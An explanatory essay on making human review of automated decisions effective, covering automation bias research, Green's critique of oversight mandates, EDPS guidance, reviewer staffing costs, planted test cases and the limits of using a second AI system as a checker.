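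The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

Some reviewers only have time to skim. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three experts to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline grades. Because the workshops were short and small, they are better evidence of how reviewers experience the work than of how many errors each method finds.

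Other reviewers have little practical power to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the group, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. Staff at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict model, had a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the model predicted. Those who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. An auditor can't infer from agreement under such a target that staff thought the model was right.

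### Green's argument against relying on review

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, and the others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. His argument has three steps:

1. Policymakers permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
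2. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably, because they accept wrong outputs and override right ones.
3. The condition therefore makes the algorithm look safe without making it safe, and agencies adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.

A good deal of evidence suggests that people often review automated output poorly. Police officers in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, but doesn't remove it.

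For the third step, Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and that it must then be good enough to deserve that influence. Telling judges to use their discretion doesn't show that a score meets either condition.

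He would move the main check from the individual case to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm is accurate and fair and that any planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't start without approval. Under his proposal, people would decide alone if a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The agency would rely mainly on software if the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In other cases, it would combine the two only if tests show that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

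Robodebt supports this argument because a published justification would have exposed its unlawful formula to outside lawyers. But officials misled colleagues about the scheme, so a written justification is useful only to the extent that outsiders can test it. Even an approved system will make mistakes in individual cases, such as misreading a payslip, and somebody has to catch them.

### When staff did catch the errors

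At a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse need an investigation. A tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, the software miscalculated some information about families' earlier contact with the agency, so workers saw wrong scores without knowing it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these cases in 2020. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that the workers' decisions matched the correct score more closely than the score on their screens. They often sent a family for investigation even when the tool had wrongly given it a low score. They could do this because they had access to the correct records, long experience of screening reports without the tool, and the freedom to disagree with it. The county limited that freedom by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval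 for overrides.

Green mentions this study as an exception, but it also helps explain his other evidence. In many of the experiments he cites, people had no more information than the algorithm, whereas the call workers could look up what it had got wrong. But the study covered only one office, and staff who had learned the job before the tool arrived. New colleagues who have always worked with the score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

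In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluations, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied whether human evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually right, and decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. Evaluators who saw the factors disagreed about as often as those who didn't, but their disagreements were more often right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu told ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other or didn't fit the applicant. An example would be a refusal that lists a steady income and low debts among its main factors.

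This seems to contradict Green, who cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. EDPS describes one in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. The difference is probably whether reviewers can check the explanation against other information. If they can't, it mainly makes the machine sound convincing. In *1 + 1 &gt; 2?*, a field experiment with an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators did much better when they had both the machine's explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant.

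### A review procedure and its price

These findings support a four-part procedure. We can estimate its staffing cost using the example of the deployer whose 17 reviewers handle 600 referred cases a day, spending ten minutes on each.

The reviewer should record her own judgement before she sees the machine's outcome. The outcome then can't influence how she reads the file, so her mistakes should be less correlated with the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this step improved decisions that people made with an algorithm's help, and EDPS recommends that auditors examine whether it would work better in a given process. If the step adds four minutes to each of 600 daily cases, the deployer needs another 40 hours of work a day, or about seven more reviewers. The deployer could instead require it for a random fifth of cases, which would at least show how much the machine's outcome sways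 reviewers. If only refusals go to reviewers, they know the outcome of every case before opening it, so the deployer also has to mix in some approvals.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the software didn't have or may have misread, and time to use it. Of the requirements for effective review, this one has the strongest support. The call workers had the correct records, and the loan officers studied by Chen and colleagues added most when they used soft information from talking to applicants. By contrast, the German bankers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues saw only the same seven facts as the model and didn't improve on its advice. Showing the reviewer the original payslip costs almost nothing, but if a third of the cases need a ten-minute phone call, the deployer needs roughly six more people.

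With both changes, the team grows from 17 to about 29, and the cost of a review rises from €8 to about €14. The extra cost can still be worthwhile. Suppose a wrong outcome costs €400, reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct outcomes, and the changes raise the share of errors they correct from 20% to 60%. For a case with a 20% chance of error, the expected net gain from a review then rises from €1.60 to about €28.

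Overriding the machine should take no more work than confirming its output, and no target should reward agreement. The evidence comes mainly from places that did the opposite, such as naviHealth and the Polish job centres, rather than from experiments that changed only these conditions. An extra hurdle doesn't always stop people, since the call workers overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval. Removing hurdles also leads to more bad overrides, like those of the American judges. Asking for a one-line reason for every decision, including confirmations, limits these somewhat without making agreement easier than overriding.

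Finally, the reviewer should learn how her cases turned out, although there is less evidence for this measure. EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards, but such training differs from feedback on real cases. Someone has to trace each case and report the outcome to the reviewer. The outcome of a loan may take years to emerge, and that of a refused application may never be known. Successful appeals and later corrections provide feedback sooner, but only on errors that somebody noticed.

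### What the EDPS guidance adds

EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a technical means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning she wants to protect the people affected. The procedure above covers the first three, provided her override reaches the system before the money moves or the letter goes out, but it does little about the fourth.

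EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from one that was not, and others received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer can therefore judge the case before seeing the AI's recommendation, have the full file and feel free to disagree, and still approve an unfair refusal because it suits her employer. The deployer has to tell reviewers that protecting applicants is part of their job, and compare their decisions across groups of applicants.

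The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 16% of errors go uncaught. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 23% do. The correlation will probably be higher if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, so separate judgements are better for finding errors. A second review doubles the cost of reviewing, which makes sense for a decision to stop someone's benefits but not for a €90 refund.

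Like Green, EDPS argues in its guidance that reviewers can't fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates people's rights, and that the organisation shouldn't use it.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can use its reviewers' override rate and an audited error rate, both of which it may already have, to calculate the largest share of errors the reviewers could be catching. Suppose an audit finds that 4% of the automated outcomes sent to reviewers are wrong, and the reviewers override 0.3% of all the outcomes they are sent. Even if every override corrected an error, they would have caught 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of the errors.

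More exactly, let $e$ be the share of automated outcomes that are wrong, with $c$ and $f$ again the shares of wrong outcomes corrected and right ones spoiled. The override rate is then

$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

so $c$ can't exceed $o/e$. If the reviewers spoil just one right outcome in 1,000, the share of errors they catch drops from 7.5% to about 5%. The audit must look at the outcomes as the software proposed them, since an audit of final outcomes leaves out the errors that reviewers have already corrected.

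A low override rate can prove that review is failing, but review can also fail when the rate is high. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, 40 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 3 | 3 | 0 | 37 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 4 | 96 | 132 |
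| Overrides selectively | 30 | 24 | 6 | 22 |

The reviewer who overrides at random looks the most independent, but she more than triples the number of errors. A manager who sets a minimum override rate will get more reviewers like her. An override rate is only meaningful when compared with the tool's error rate. EDPS reports an audit that found Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. That would be ideal if the tool was wrong in exactly the other 5%, and alarming if it was wrong in 20%.

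Planted test cases measure $c$ and $f$ directly. In airport security, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she missed one. A lender could plant an application that lists the applicant's monthly pay as yearly income. It should also plant ordinary cases with correct outcomes, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. Reviewers should know that tests exist but not which cases they are, and the software must keep the planted outcomes from taking effect.

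A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. Planting one error per reviewer per day would take up less than 3% of the 17 reviewers' working time and produce 100 results in six days, which is enough to judge the team, but judging an individual takes months. The tests also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. A reviewer who handles 36 cases a day, of which 0.5% are wrong, sees a real error only about once every six working days.

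Planted cases contain only the errors their writers thought of. If Robodebt's managers had written the cases, they would have marked a reviewer wrong for rejecting an averaged debt. It is worth paying an outside lawyer or claimants' adviser to write some of them.

Review times are easier to collect but prove less. If a file takes at least two minutes to read and most confirmations take 15 seconds, reviewers aren't reading most of the files they confirm. A long time doesn't show that the reviewer was thinking, since she may have been away from her desk. Comparing times across cases is more informative. Careful reviewers should take longer over complicated files, and if an override takes ten times as long as a confirmation, the procedure may be discouraging reviewers from disagreeing. Speed shouldn't become a target. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx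 cases they had cleared, which signalled that the company valued volume.

### When a second AI can do the review

A second AI system could replace the human reviewer and check every outcome without tiring, for pennies per case, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so buying the checker from another vendor doesn't ensure that its errors will be independent.

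Suppose the first system gets 40 of 1,000 outcomes wrong, and the second catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If the systems share no errors, 4 remain. If they share half, the second system passes those 20 and misses 2 of the other 20, so 22 remain. A deployer can estimate the overlap by running the second system on errors that human audits have found. It shouldn't rely on how often the two systems agree in live cases, because they agree when they share an error as well as when both are right.

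The second system's input matters as much as the model it uses. If it receives only "annual income: €3,000" and the lender's minimum of €15,000, it will confirm the refusal. If it receives the original payslip without the first system's reading, and a bank statement to compare it with, it has a good chance of detecting the mistake. Like a human reviewer, it should answer before it receives the first system's outcome.

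An AI reviewer can reasonably stand in for a person if the right answer can be checked against evidence, the AI has passed the same planted tests as the human staff, and the law doesn't require a person. Evidence can show, for example, whether a reply matches the current returns policy or whether a refund matches the order. Deciding whether someone's hardship deserves an exception is different, because there is no answer key to test the AI reviewer against.

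For many other decisions, the second AI is more useful for picking out cases to review than for settling them. Suppose it flags 18 of the 40 errors above and, by mistake, 3% of the 960 right outcomes. A person would then have about 47 cases to examine instead of 1,000, nearly 40% of them containing an error, and would have time to phone the applicant. The other 22 errors would still get through, so a person also has to check some of the cases on which the two systems agree.
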